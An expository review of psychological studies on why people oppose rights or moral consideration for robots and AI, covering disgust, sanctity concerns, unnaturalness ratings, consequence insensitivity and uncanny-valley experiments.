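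The identity threat scale seems more relevant. Participants rated, for example, whether robot technology is "challenging the very essence of what it means to be human", which is close to what category violation means. The scores had no linear relation to moral exclusion, but answers to the three items were only weakly correlated with each other (the reliability was .50, and researchers usually want at least .70). Random error of that size would reduce a true correlation of .30 to about .30 × √.50 = .21, which is still far from zero. The more serious problem is that the items may not measure the same thing, in which case their average has no clear meaning.

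The wording of the identity threat items is also ambiguous. An enthusiast who thinks machines will soon have minds could happily agree that they challenge what it means to be human. Pauketat and Anthis found signs of a curved relation between identity threat and moral exclusion, which could occur if both enthusiasts and alarmed people agreed with the items, but they conclude that the pattern isn't clear.

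Techno-animism is the idea that technological objects can have a spirit, a life force or some degree of personhood. The scale for it may come closest to measuring category violation, because one of its three final items states the opposite belief: "The boundaries between humanity, nature, and technology are vague and interchangeable". Someone who believes this sees no fixed boundary for a robot to cross. People who scored high on the scale were much less inclined to exclude AIs, as the category-violation explanation predicts. But they also expected future AIs to think and feel more, so mind attribution could explain the result equally well.

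### Religion and the wrongness of hurting a robot

In *Religion-related Values Differently Influence Moral Attitude for Robots*, Ikari, Sato and colleagues studied related beliefs in a much larger sample, with 1,802 people in the United States and 1,979 in Japan. They measured how wrong people thought it was to mistreat a robot, rather than support for legal rights. Participants looked at pictures of three humanoid robots and then rated 13 short stories, such as one in which somebody keeps firing a pellet gun at a robot in the woods.

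Japanese participants objected to the mistreatment more than Americans did, by about half a standard deviation. Belief in the supernatural was associated with slightly less concern for robots in the United States (β = −.07) and slightly more in Japan (β = .08). How often people visited a church, temple or shrine was not clearly related to their concern in either country.

These small figures bear on whether religion is a common cause of sanctity concerns and views on robots. Atari and colleagues found that purity scores correlate with religiosity at .72. If religion were the only link between purity scores and Americans' views on hurting robots, the two should correlate at about .72 × −.07 = −.05, which is close to zero. This estimate is rough because the two teams measured religion differently, and Ikari and colleagues also controlled for empathy, age and several other variables. Still,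 if a strong link were found between sanctity concerns and indifference to robot abuse, religious belief alone would be unlikely to explain it. Religion might explain more about views on voting or marriage for robots, since many religions have firm teachings about marriage.

Beliefs about humanity's place in the world predicted more. Ikari and colleagues measured anthropocentrism, the view that humans are the centre of the world and their well-being is what ultimately matters. More anthropocentric Americans cared less about the robots (β = −.22). For Japan, the paper describes the relation as negative but prints a coefficient of .06, so either the description or the sign is wrong. Once the model included anthropocentrism and animism, religious belief no longer predicted anything on its own.

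Anthropocentrism is a belief about rank, and someone could rank humans and machines equally while still seeing a clear boundary between them. Ikari and colleagues nevertheless suspect that the boundary matters. They suggest that Americans are comfortable with a sharp distinction between humans and robots, and may reject a robot that comes too close to being human.

Ikari and colleagues offer this explanation partly to account for an unexpected result. In Japan, people who tend to treat objects as if they were alive cared more about the robots (β = .19), as expected, but in the United States they cared slightly less (−.06). The American result appears to conflict with the American survey by Pauketat and Anthis, in which techno-animists were far more sympathetic to AIs, but the two measures differ. Ikari and colleagues asked about attachment to things such as handmade objects and about whether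 the ocean is conscious, while Pauketat and Anthis asked about technology in particular. Americans who treat plants or handmade objects as if they were alive may still regard a robot as a fake person.

### Three videos of robot abuse

Yang and colleagues showed each participant one of three videos, each about 35 seconds long. In one, a person tears the legs off a spider-like robot one at a time. In the other two, people laugh at a robot while they kick and push it until it falls. One of these robots is little more than a pair of walking legs, and the other is a humanoid, the Unitree G1. Participants then reported how angry they felt and how willing they would be to get physically close to the robot, talk with it and be its friend.

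The two-legged robots aroused more anger than the spider, by 1.14 points for the walking legs and 1.09 for the humanoid. Participants were also more willing to accept them as friends. Yang and colleagues attribute this to human likeness, but the videos also differ in how the robots are treated. Viewers may have thought that the person pulling off the spider's legs was testing a machine and that the people laughing and kicking were bullies. One participant who saw the spider video thought it was probably a test.

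To study moral foundations, the researchers subtracted each person's average score on the binding foundations from their average on care and fairness. They called the result progressivism and split participants at the median into high and low groups. The high group was more willing to be physically near the robot, for example to stand next to it, averaging 5.97 against 5.46 for the low group. The standard errors imply that the true difference is between roughly 0.1 and 0.9 points. The paper reports no difference between the groups in anger, or in willingness to befriend or confide in the robot.

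The result is weak evidence for the role of disgust in opposition to robot rights. Disgust makes people avoid contact, but people also keep away from things they fear or find unfamiliar. Both groups were on the whole willing to stand next to the robot, and standing next to a robot has little to do with granting it rights.

The difference between the groups did not depend significantly on which robot people saw. If people in the low group objected to robots that blur the line between humans and machines, the difference should have been larger for more humanlike robots. The experiment was a weak test of this, because only 33 people in the low group saw the spider, and the average rating of how human the robots seemed rose only from 2.01 for the spider to 2.76 for the humanoid.

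### How the combined score hides sanctity

Even if the result for physical distance is reliable, it can't be attributed to sanctity concerns. Purity is one of three foundations in the binding average, so one extra point on purity lowers the progressivism score by only a third of a point. People with very different purity scores can therefore fall into the same group, as three invented participants show. The median progressivism score in the study was 1.63.

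| Participant | Care and fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity | Progressivism | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.6 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 5.6 − 4.0 = 1.6 | Low |
| B | 5.6 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 5.6 − 4.0 = 1.6 | Low |
| C | 6.8 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 6.0 | 6.8 − 5.0 = 1.8 | High |

A and B are four points apart on purity but get the same overall score. C cares as much about purity as A does but belongs to the high group because of a strong concern for care and fairness. If strong sanctity concerns made people keep their distance from robots, A and C would both do so, and their answers would partly offset each other when the researchers compared the groups. The groups could also differ in physical distance entirely because of concerns about care, fairness, loyalty or authority.

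Splitting at the median loses more information. It puts A and C in opposite groups even though their progressivism scores are nearly the same, and it treats A as identical to someone with a score of −1. When scores follow a bell curve, a median split reduces a correlation to about 80 per cent of its real size and loses about as much precision as discarding a third of the participants.

Yang and colleagues could fix this by entering the five moral foundations separately, as Laakasuo and colleagues did for mind upload. They could also sort the written answers about robot laws into support and opposition and compare the two groups' purity scores. With 201 people, a correlation would have a margin of error of about .14, so the study could detect a moderate link but not rule out a small one.

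### What people mean by "not a living being"

Yang and colleagues also asked participants to explain in writing whether the treatment was morally acceptable and whether society should protect robots by law. A typical answer from people in the low group who saw the spider lose its legs was that this was fine because the robot was "not a living being". They mostly opposed protective laws and said the robot was its owner's property.

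People in the high group who saw the same video also pointed out that the robot wasn't alive, and several thought property law was all the protection it needed. The groups differed more over the two-legged robots. In the low group, roughly 40 per cent favoured some legal protection, and many criticized the character of the people kicking them. In the high group, people more often said that protection should depend on what robots become, for instance whether they become sentient.

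Yang and colleagues conclude that a robot's appearance determines whether people give it moral consideration, and that people's moral foundations shape how they reason about it. The claim about moral foundations rests on themes the researchers found after sorting the answers by group, and they report few counts of how common each theme was. The claim would be more convincing if the answers had been classified by readers who didn't know which group each came from.

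"Not a living being" can refer to a robot's category, but it can equally be shorthand for having no feelings, since most of the living things that people worry about hurting can feel pain. One participant said in a single sentence that the robot isn't alive and that it has no feelings or emotions. But not all living things have feelings, and few people feel guilty about mowing grass. A follow-up question could separate the two reasons by asking whether a robot that felt pain but wasn't alive would deserve protection. Participants who said yes would be basing their objection on the robot's lack of feelings.

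Neither reason amounts to disgust. A person can say without disgust that a robot isn't alive, and most of the answers about the spider read that way. Participants sounded curious or indifferent, and one wondered how many legs the spider could lose and still move.

Banks (2021), in *From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy*, showed 442 American participants a video in which a robot called Ray introduced itself. Ray looked like a human, a spider or a one-eyed machine, depending on the participant. Participants then made up a story, a few sentences long, about somebody treating Ray in a particular way, such as with care, unfairness or loyalty.

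In the stories of good treatment, people often included Ray in human life. They made friends with it, asked how it was or defended its place in a queue. Bad treatment often meant excluding Ray or treating it as a thing. A restaurant hostess left it out when she counted a party of four, and one sign read "no AI allowed". Banks concludes that whether people think a robot can be wronged may depend on whether they uphold or play down the boundary between humans and machines.

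If treating a robot well means treating it as partly human, someone who considers the boundary between humans and robots fixed may see kindness to robots as a mistake or even an affront. Category violation could plausibly produce opposition to robot rights in this way, but the stories don't show that it does. Participants wrote what Banks asked for, and some of her instructions already mentioned equal rights or opportunities, so even a touching story about a robot's friend may not reflect its writer's own view of robots.

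In the stories about purity, participants had to imagine someone keeping the robot, Ray, "pure" or corrupting it. They wrote about wiping it clean, letting it watch only wholesome television, spraying it with graffiti or teaching it to swear. In one story, the abuser degraded the robot by telling it that it was unnatural. The stories do not measure how much the participants themselves cared about sanctity. Banks also collected data on participants' moral values but did not analyse them in this paper.

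### Moral dumbfounding

People's stated reasons for a moral judgment may differ from their actual reasons. Moral dumbfounding means sticking to a moral judgment while being unable to justify it. Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy described it in an unpublished paper in 2000, after interviewing about 30 students about acts meant to be offensive but harmless. In the best-known story, a brother and sister called Julie and Mark have sex once, use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Students who condemned this often mentioned the danger of inbreeding or emotional damage. When the interviewer pointed out that the story ruled these out, many gave up the reason but still condemned the act, and some said they just knew it was wrong.

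Haidt took this as evidence that moral judgments usually come from quick intuitions, such as a flash of disgust, and that people look for reasons afterwards. Applied to robots, this would mean that someone recoils from the thought of a robot spouse and only then decides that robots have no feelings, because that sounds like a respectable objection. Surveys would then record mind attribution as the reason for the opposition, even though it had not caused it.

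Critics doubt that the students lacked reasons. In *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark* (2015), Royzman, Kim and Leeman reported that people tended not to believe the story's claim that the siblings' night together was harmless. Someone who thinks incest is likely to end badly has a good reason to condemn it, and an interviewer can't remove that reason by disallowing it. Others thought it wrong to break a moral rule even when nobody gets hurt, which is also a reason. After the researchers excluded everyone who endorsed either kind of reason, hardly anybody was dumbfounded.

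McHugh and colleagues replied in 2020 that agreeing with a reason when a researcher offers it doesn't show that the judgment was based on it. They tested whether people could state the reason themselves and applied it consistently to other cases, and found that some people were still dumbfounded by this stricter standard. The dispute is partly about the burden of proof. Dumbfounding almost disappears if any reason a person accepts counts, but requiring well-articulated and consistent reasons will make a great deal of ordinary moral thinking look dumbfounded.

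The written answers that Yang and colleagues collected can't show how common dumbfounding is among opponents of robot rights, because nobody challenged the participants' reasons. A participant who wrote only that it was a robot may have had nothing more to say or may have thought the point too obvious to explain. To measure dumbfounding, an interviewer would have to rule out each reason in turn, for example by asking people to suppose that the robot feels pain and that protecting it would burden nobody. The criticism from Royzman, Kim and Leeman would then apply even more strongly, since it is easier to believe that contraception worked than that a machine is in pain.

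Failing to explain a view would not prove disgust either. People can struggle to explain a rule they learned as children, or any principle so basic that they have never had to defend it.

Some of the answers that most resemble dumbfounding came from people who sympathized with the robot. One participant thought that pulling off the spider's legs was morally acceptable but wrote, "I still felt hurt seeing it, which I can't explain". Another, who had watched a two-legged robot being kicked, wrote that it "felt wrong even if it isn't human".

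## Ratings of unnaturalness, and tests of whether opposition yields to good consequences

When people explain their views on robots in their own words, it is often unclear whether they object to what the machine is or to what it might cause. Some researchers have asked more directly, by having people rate whether a use of AI is unnatural separately from whether it is risky or dishonest. Others have asked opponents of a technology whether they would still object if it proved safe and beneficial. The results suggest that people reject romance and sex with robots for reasons that go well beyond risk. The results for robot rights are much less clear, and only the research on genetically modified food also measured disgust sensitivity.

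### One hundred uses and treatments of AI

Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, surveyed a sample of 589 Americans that matched the population in sex, age and politics. An earlier version, *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable*, lists romance with robots and with chatbots separately. The full list has 100 items, half about personal life and half about organizations, and 20 of them concern how people treat AI itself. Each participant judged 12 items drawn at random from one half, so about 70 people judged each item.

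For each item, participants ticked whichever of five statements they thought applied: it is risky, it benefits someone, it is dishonest, it is unnatural, or it reduces accountability. They then rated the item from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). An unnaturalness score of 0.97 means 97 per cent of the people who judged an item ticked "unnatural". The researchers chose these five from 12 candidates because they best predicted acceptability in a pilot with 120 people.

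Average acceptability ranged from 1.31, for letting an AI decide whether to launch nuclear bombs, to 6.01, for thanking an AI assistant. To test how well the five qualities predicted these averages, the researchers fitted an equation to 99 items, used it to predict the remaining one, and repeated this for every item. The predictions accounted for 91.4 per cent of the variation, compared with 69.6 per cent when the equation used only risk and benefit. People evidently weigh more than risks and benefits, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of unnaturalness from the effects of dishonesty and accountability.

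The 91.4 per cent may overstate how well the ratings explain people's attitudes, because someone who already dislikes the thought of a robot nanny may tick every negative box on the list just to express that dislike. Eriksson and colleagues therefore separated the participants who found an item acceptable from those who found it unacceptable. Across the 100 items, the two groups' unnaturalness scores correlated at .55, so they agreed to a fair extent about which uses are unnatural despite disagreeing about whether they are acceptable. They agreed much less about benefit (.20).

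The researchers then averaged the two groups' scores with equal weight, so that an item could no longer score as unnatural merely because most people disliked it. With these scores, the five qualities predicted 46.6 per cent of the variation. This strictest figure could be too low, because so few people approve of the most unpopular items that their average scores are unreliable. The true strength of the relationship is probably between the two figures.

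### Romance with a robot

The researchers also fitted separate equations for personal uses, organizational uses and treatments of AI. The table applies the equation for personal uses to a romantic relationship with an AI robot.

| Quality | Share who ticked it | Coefficient | Effect on predicted acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | | 3.90 |
| Risk | 0.42 | −1.04 | −0.44 |
| Benefit | 0.11 | 2.72 | +0.30 |
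| Dishonesty | 0.26 | −1.16 | −0.30 |
| Unnaturalness | 0.97 | −1.59 | −1.54 |
| Reduced accountability | 0.12 | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| Prediction | | | 1.91 |

The actual average was 1.89. The researchers fitted the equation to 40 items that included this one, which makes the match less impressive, but the breakdown is still informative. Unnaturalness lowers the prediction by about 1.54 points and risk by only 0.44. No other item on the list had a higher unnaturalness score.

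The lack of obvious benefit matters nearly as much. Only 11 per cent thought that robot romance benefits anyone. If 63 per cent had thought so, the predicted acceptability would have been 2.72 × (0.63 − 0.11) = 1.41 points higher. Across all items, unnaturalness and benefit correlated at −.62, by far the strongest correlation between unnaturalness and another quality. People may see no benefit in what strikes them as unnatural, or may be quicker to call something unnatural when they see no benefit in it.

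Participants judged romance with a voice or text system almost as harshly. Ninety-one per cent called it unnatural, and its average acceptability rating was 2.11. Revulsion at physical contact with a machine therefore can't be the main reason for these ratings.

For sex with a robot, 94 per cent of participants ticked "unnatural". The equation predicts an acceptability of 2.40, but the average was 1.99, which suggests that participants had an objection the five boxes didn't cover. They may have disapproved of casual or paid sex in general, since the same traits predicted condemnation of both robot and human brothels in the Helsinki experiments.

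Participants gave merging physically with AI to enhance one's cognitive abilities an average acceptability rating of 2.70, but gave merging with AI to regain physical abilities lost through injury or illness 4.36. The first was called unnatural by 64 per cent of them and the second by 44 per cent. A machine enters the body in both cases, so the difference in ratings suggests that people do not object mainly to a breach of the body's boundary. According to the equation, the lower unnaturalness score accounts for only 0.32 points of the difference in acceptability (1.59 × 0.20), while greater perceived benefit accounts for 0.95 points (2.72 × 0.35).

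A defender of the category-violation explanation could answer that repair restores a person to normal, whereas enhancement produces something new. Judgments of unnaturalness would then depend on what the person becomes, and a pacemaker would not seem unnatural. This answer is reasonable, but it implies that people do not see every combination of human and machine as crossing a fixed boundary.

### Courtesy, deletion and the treatment of AI

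The 20 items on the treatment of AI are more relevant to robot rights, and the table shows seven of them. The last column gives each item's acceptability as predicted from its scores, using the equation that Eriksson and colleagues fitted to all 20 items.

| Treatment | Called unnatural | Actual acceptability | Predicted acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thanking an AI assistant | 19% | 6.01 | 6.04 |
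| Shutting down an AI that claims to be conscious and asks to continue | 38% | 5.24 | 4.26 |
| Deleting a companion that asks not to be "killed" | 54% | 4.75 | 4.20 |
| Requiring employees to be courteous to AI | 65% | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Respecting an AI's requests about its working conditions | 52% | 4.17 | 4.18 |
| Treating an AI with human-like intelligence as property | 38% | 3.65 | 4.03 |
| Regularly insulting a voice assistant | 45% | 2.82 | 3.86 |

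People can find something unnatural and still accept it, particularly if it seems safe and honest. Nearly two-thirds of participants called it unnatural to require courtesy to AI at work, yet the item's average rating was above the midpoint of 4. The average rating for deleting a companion that says it has developed feelings was also above the midpoint. Among the personal uses, 58 per cent thought it unnatural to rely on AI for emotional support in a crisis, but that item averaged 4.25.

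The unnaturalness scores don't consistently indicate support for or opposition to robot rights. Someone who finds compulsory courtesy unnatural probably thinks that machines shouldn't be treated like people. But among those who call deleting the companion unnatural, some may mean that a program shouldn't plead for its life, and others that it is perverse to destroy something that does. Although both groups give the same answer, the first would presumably resist rights for the companion and the second might support them.

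The equation's largest errors are on two items: participants were about a point more opposed to insulting a voice assistant than predicted, and about a point more willing to shut down an AI that claims to be conscious. The equation is imprecise because it estimates the effects of five predictors from only 20 items, but the errors suggest that something other than the five qualities affects these judgments. Perhaps people think that habitual rudeness reflects badly on the user, and that an owner is entitled to switch off a machine whatever it claims.

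Eriksson and colleagues describe the combination of courtesy and willingness to terminate as a paradox. It is less puzzling if participants thought the machine felt nothing. Thanking an assistant takes a few seconds and maintains a habit of politeness, and shutting down a machine that only claims to be conscious hurts nobody. The survey had no question about what the AI in each item could feel, so it can't test this explanation. Participants also didn't reject every claim an AI might make. Their ratings for respecting its requests about working conditions were close to neutral, and on average they leaned against treating a very intelligent system as property.

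### Differences between items and differences between people

These scores are all averages for items, so they help to explain why people in general find robot romance less acceptable than a thank-you, but not why one person objects to robot romance more than another does. About 70 people judged the robot romance item, and 97 per cent of them ticked "unnatural". Since only about two people did not, seeing robot romance as unnatural can't explain much of the disagreement about it.

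Differences between items accounted for 36.7 per cent of the variation in individual acceptability ratings. The rest came from differences between people, their reactions to particular items, and random noise. Any effect of disgust sensitivity or sanctity concerns on who objects most would be in that remainder. The survey measured neither trait, so it can't show whether easily disgusted people were more likely to call a use of AI unnatural, or to reject one they called unnatural.

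Calling something unnatural is also different from being disgusted by it. Most people find mouldy bread revolting even though mould is natural, and hardly anyone minds artificial things like spectacles. "Unnatural" can also mean awkward, unfamiliar or contrary to God's plan. Participants who had experience of a particular use tended to call it unnatural less often, perhaps because the word partly meant "new to me". However, people choose many of these experiences, and those who find a use unnatural are less likely to try it. Participants had almost no familiarity with robot romance, averaging 1.05 on a scale from 1 to 5, so its unnaturalness score reflects the opinions of people who know it only as an idea.

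### Consequence insensitivity

A person who calls robot romance unnatural might still drop the objection if it made lonely people happier and did no harm. Consequence insensitivity means that a person says they would still oppose something even if it proved safe and beneficial. People who oppose something because it violates a category should often be consequence-insensitive, since good results would not change the category's boundaries. Opposition based on perceived harm should end once the harm is gone.

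Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016), in *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food in the United States*, used questions that psychologists had developed for values people refuse to trade. Participants first say whether they oppose the practice, then whether they agree with three statements about it. Agreeing that it should be prohibited however great the benefits and however minor the risks indicates consequence insensitivity. Agreeing that allowing a little is as wrong as allowing twice as much indicates quantity insensitivity. Agreeing that the practice would be wrong even in a country where everyone thought otherwise indicates universalism.

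These questions record what people say about an imagined case. Someone who ticks "no matter how great the benefits" may hold a principle that no benefit could outweigh, may not believe the benefits would arrive, or may just want to express strong disapproval.

### Moral opposition to using AI

In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues tested whether people oppose AI regardless of its consequences, which is called consequence insensitivity. They first found that American news headlines from 2018 to 2024 used moral language about AI roughly as much as about vaccines and genetically modified organisms. They then surveyed representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI. Between 6 and 44 per cent of participants were outright opponents, and most of these opponents gave answers that indicated consequence insensitivity, quantity insensitivity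 and universalism.

The result may not hold for every use of AI. In an earlier version of the paper, most opponents disregarded risks and benefits for three of the four uses studied (AI-generated art, AI companionship and legal AI), but not for the fourth. Art and legal advice have no obvious connection with sexual morality or infection, so disgust in its ordinary sense is unlikely to explain why people refuse to weigh consequences in those cases.

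Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues also found that a single underlying factor best explained moral attitudes to the different uses, so a person who objects more than most to an AI companion also tends to object more than most to AI art. This is compatible with the very different averages that Eriksson and colleagues found. Nearly everyone may rate a robot lover below an AI secretary, while the people who rate one most harshly also rate the other most harshly.

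A single practical worry could produce such broad resistance, although co-author Michael Inzlicht argues that practical worries cannot explain it in the abstract of a talk, Heterodox Academy's *Can We Think Clearly About AI?* (2026). A person who distrusts AI companies, for example, has a reason to be wary of their AI companions, art generators and legal tools. The single factor shows that the attitudes are correlated, but not that a moral intuition explains the correlation.

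Opponents usually defended their views in practical terms, even though they had said that practical results wouldn't change their minds. The researchers take this as a sign that the moral attitude comes first and the arguments later. Critics of research on moral dumbfounding would say that the arguments may be sincere and that opponents exaggerated when they said results wouldn't change their minds.

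The behavioural evidence is harder to dismiss as exaggeration. The researchers invited participants from two of the surveys to do a task 75 or 573 days later. People whose earlier moralization scores were one standard deviation higher used AI 42 per cent less, even when it was to their advantage. The opponents gave up a benefit for a view they had held for months. The result still doesn't isolate the effect of moral conviction, because people who had tried AI and found it useless might both condemn it and avoid it.

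The traits behind this opposition are less certain. The abstract of a two-study version reports that individual differences predicted opposition to particular uses of AI, but it doesn't name the traits, so it provides no evidence that disgust sensitivity or sanctity concerns were among them. Refusing to use AI is also little evidence of wanting to deny it rights, because someone who thought a chatbot could suffer might refuse to make it work, just as a vegetarian refuses meat for the animal's sake.

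Another way to test consequence insensitivity is to describe AI as better than people at a job and see who still objects. Harvard University's D3 institute describes one such study of occupations. Resistance to AI clergy, childcare workers and therapists did not change when participants considered an AI that was better, faster and cheaper than a human. For jobs such as clerk or data entry keyer, better performance increased support.

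Opposition to AI in religious roles suggests a sanctity concern, but opposition to AI therapists fits that explanation poorly. In the survey by Eriksson and colleagues, 73 per cent called it unnatural to rely on AI for spiritual guidance and 33 per cent called it risky. For relying on an AI psychologist as a main source of mental health support, 42 per cent chose "unnatural" and 81 per cent chose "risky". People who refuse an AI therapist at any level of performance may doubt that a machine can be better at caring for someone, whatever the researchers tell them.

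### Disgust and genetically modified food

Psychologists have debated for much longer whether opposition to genetically modified food is insensitive to consequences, and in that research they did measure disgust sensitivity. Scott and colleagues analysed answers from 859 Americans who resembled the population in age, gender and income. After excluding people with inconsistent answers, they found that 64 per cent of the rest opposed genetic modification of plants and animals. Of these opponents, 71 per cent, whom the researchers call absolutists, agreed that it should be prohibited whatever the risks and benefits.

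The absolutists were the most easily disgusted group. They averaged 2.33 on the Disgust Scale–Revised, compared with 2.11 for other opponents and 1.88 for supporters. The gap between absolutists and other opponents was about a third of a standard deviation, so their scores overlapped a great deal.

Participants also read about people eating modified food, such as a woman called Mary who eats tomatoes with added genes that keep them fresh. They rated their disgust from 1 to 9. Absolutists averaged 5.48, other opponents 4.42 and supporters 2.62. Unlike most research on robots and uploads, this study had the same people complete a trait questionnaire and report their disgust at the technology itself.

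Perceived risk predicted support for legal restrictions much better than disgust did. In a model that also included perceived benefits and trust in institutions, the standardized coefficient was .55 for perceived risk and .12 for disgust at the food. When disgust sensitivity replaced disgust at the food, the coefficients were .58 for perceived risk and .06 for disgust sensitivity. Gray and Schein (2016), in *No Absolutism Here*, therefore argue that the supposed absolutists do care about harm.

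Scott and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that controlling for perceived risk hides part of the effect of disgust, because people who feel disgusted by a food may conclude that it is dangerous. When they allowed disgust to influence perceived risk, the total effect on support for restrictions rose to .34 for disgust and .18 for disgust sensitivity. These larger figures assume that disgust comes before perceived risk. If people first decide that the food is dangerous and then feel disgusted, much of the .34 should be attributed to perceived risk.

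The researchers also asked the same people about fishing that kills dolphins, to check whether every absolute objection involves disgust. Seventy-two per cent of participants opposed it absolutely, compared with about 46 per cent for modified food. But these opponents felt more anger than disgust, and only anger distinguished them from people who opposed the fishing less absolutely, whereas only disgust did so for modified food. Insensitivity to consequences is therefore not enough to show that someone is disgusted. People can refuse to accept dolphin deaths in exchange for any benefit because they care about dolphins, and a supporter of robot rights could also refuse to let anyone torture a feeling machine for profit.

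To see whether absolutists can change their minds, the researchers ran an online pilot with 355 people. Some rated ten arguments for genetically modified food, including that it could prevent blindness among the poor, before answering the questions on absolute opposition. Others answered those questions first. Absolute opposition was 35 per cent among those who answered first and 29 per cent among those who rated the arguments first, a difference that chance could easily produce. If the groups were about equal in size, the results are consistent with anything from a slight increase to a fall of about 16 percentage points. The arguments did not win over most absolutists, but the pilot can't rule out that they persuaded some.

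### Disgust or fear?

Royzman, Cusimano and Leeman (2017), in *What lies beneath?*, suspected that people call many kinds of unpleasant things disgusting without feeling anything like nausea. They also spread their study of 130 students over six weeks, because participants who answered questions on disgust and on modified food in one sitting might guess the hypothesis.

The students responded to the seven pathogen items of the Three-Domain Disgust Scale in two sessions, three weeks apart. In one session they gave the standard ratings of how disgusting each item was. In the other they reported specific reactions, such as feeling nauseated, gagging, losing their appetite, feeling "creeped out" or wanting to tell someone off. Three weeks after the second session they completed a seemingly unrelated survey on social and political attitudes. They indicated whether society should restrict modified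 food, nuclear power and stem-cell research, however great the benefits and minor the risks.

The table shows how various scores correlated with this absolute opposition.

| Measure | Modified food | Average for the three technologies |
|---|---|---|
| Rating items as "disgusting" | .25 | .25 |
| Feeling creeped out | .25 | .23 |
| Nausea, gagging and loss of appetite | .03 | −.01 |
| Purity subscale | .35 | .46 |
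| Fairness subscale | .21 | .23 |
| Traditionalism | .29 | .39 |

The usual disgust rating again predicted opposition to modified food, this time with a different scale and weeks between the measures. But the link disappeared when the researchers asked about nausea, gagging and appetite, the reactions most specific to disgust. Feeling creeped out predicted opposition as well as the usual disgust rating did. A check with 42 of the students indicated that they took "creeped out" to mean nervous about a possible threat, not sick. Royzman and colleagues conclude that absolute opponents of new technologies are prone to a fear of strange things that might be dangerous.

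Their interpretation would also explain why the usual disgust rating predicted opposition to nuclear power about as well as opposition to the other technologies, even though nuclear power is not a food. The correlation was .17 for nuclear power, which narrowly missed statistical significance, and .19 for stem cells. However, the measure of fear is unusual because students rated how creeped out they felt by mould, sores and dog mess, all of which can carry disease. Students who felt more creeped out also felt more nauseated (r = .59). A questionnaire on fear of heights or burglars would provide a cleaner test. The two teams published further evidence in 2018 and still disagreed.

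Researchers who found that easily disgusted people oppose robot rights would need to ask about nausea and unease separately, as Royzman and colleagues did.

Purity scores predicted absolute opposition better than any measure of disgust or fear did. Their correlation of .46 with opposition to the three technologies together is substantial, and suggests that sanctity concerns matter well beyond sex and the body. Part of the correlation may be an artefact of wording. People who endorse rules regardless of consequences would tend to agree both that people should avoid disgusting acts even when no one is harmed, as in the original purity subscale, and that society should restrict a technology even when its risks are minor, as in the outcome measure. Because this is a simple correlation, religiosity could also account for some of it.

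### What "no matter the benefits" means

Absolute answers about modified food are also common outside the United States. In Inbar, Scott and Rozin's *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*, which drew on 1,599 people in three countries, 93.1 per cent of French opponents and 87.4 per cent of German opponents were consequence-insensitive. Proportions this high might mean that nearly all opposition is a matter of principle, or equally that almost anyone who dislikes a technology will agree with a strongly worded statement against it.

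*Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food "Morally Absolutist"?* defends the simpler account that people oppose the food because they consider it unsafe and of doubtful value. On this view, opponents asked to imagine great benefits and minor risks don't really imagine them, and instead judge the food as they believe it to be. The pilot with the ten arguments can't rule this out, because absolutists may not have believed the promised benefits.

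The same question would be even harder to interpret for robot rights, because it matters who benefits. Suppose a survey asks whether robots should be denied legal protection however great the benefits of granting it. A respondent who thinks only of benefits to humans might say yes because they believe robots feel nothing and protecting them is pointless. If the benefits included sparing robots real pain, that reason would no longer apply, and a respondent who still said yes would need a different one.

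## Laboratory studies of machines that seem too human

People who call robot romance unnatural have usually only imagined it. In experiments, researchers can show or describe a machine to people and vary one feature, such as its face or whether it can feel. If people object to robots because robots violate the boundary between humans and machines, their discomfort should grow as a machine becomes more humanlike. Most of these experiments measure how eerie or threatening a machine seems, and few measure what people think they owe it.

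### The uncanny valley

The uncanny valley is a dip in people's liking for figures that look almost human. The roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed in 1970 that people like a robot more as it becomes more humanlike, until it is so realistic that its remaining flaws disturb them. Liking then drops sharply and recovers only when the figure looks just like a healthy person. Diel and MacDorman (2021) describe this curve as N-shaped. Mori placed corpses and prosthetic hands in the valley, and he thought that movement deepened it. Experiments have given his idea mixed support, and researchers who accept it disagree about the cause.

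### Hard to classify, or badly matched?

In 1906 Ernst Jentsch argued that eerie feelings come from doubt about whether something is alive or human. If he was right, the eeriest face should be the one that people find hardest to classify. According to a rival theory, people feel uneasy when a figure's features don't belong together, as when a computer-generated face has real eyes, even when they have no doubt about what they are looking at.

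MacDorman and Chattopadhyay (2016), in *Reducing consistency in human realism increases the uncanny valley effect*, tested both theories on 548 American students. They blended photographs of six people, a dog, a parrot and four objects, including a Ferrari and a washing machine, in steps with computer models of the same subjects. They blended some images evenly, but in others they treated the eyes, eyelashes and mouth separately, so that a face could have modelled eyes and real skin. Students had three seconds to sort each image as real or computer animated, and later rated how eerie and how warm it seemed.

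The faces that students found hardest to classify were 0.57 to 0.72 standard deviations less eerie than the pure computer models, which students sorted fastest and with the most agreement. Mismatched features did make human faces eerier, by 0.26 standard deviations when the eyes and mouth were the more artificial part and 0.13 when they were the more realistic part. The corresponding increases were 0.14 and 0.24 for animals, and at most 0.03 for objects, such as a Ferrari with real headlights and modelled bodywork.

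These results count against Jentsch's theory but give only modest support to its rival. The effects of mismatched features are small, and they don't explain the largest difference in the data. The eeriest image was a pure computer model, which has no deliberate mismatch. MacDorman and Chattopadhyay assume that the modelling process makes some features more realistic than others, but they could neither confirm this nor rule it out. Critics also argued that people might be avoiding figures they can't categorize, as they might avoid a stranger. MacDorman and Chattopadhyay (2017) replied in *Categorization-based stranger avoidance does not explain the uncanny valley effect* that eeriness arises when people perceive some features as belonging to one category and the rest to another.

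Being unsure what something is differs from thinking that it violates a category. A person can be certain that an android is a machine and object to it because they think machines shouldn't look human. So the experiment is evidence against confusion as the cause of discomfort, but not against category violation. Mismatched features are close to what Mary Douglas meant by "matter out of place." But a partly modelled dog also seemed eerie, and it has nothing to do with the boundary between humans and machines. The students also only rated pictures, and had no reason to consider whether anyone should build such a thing.

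### Who finds androids eerie?

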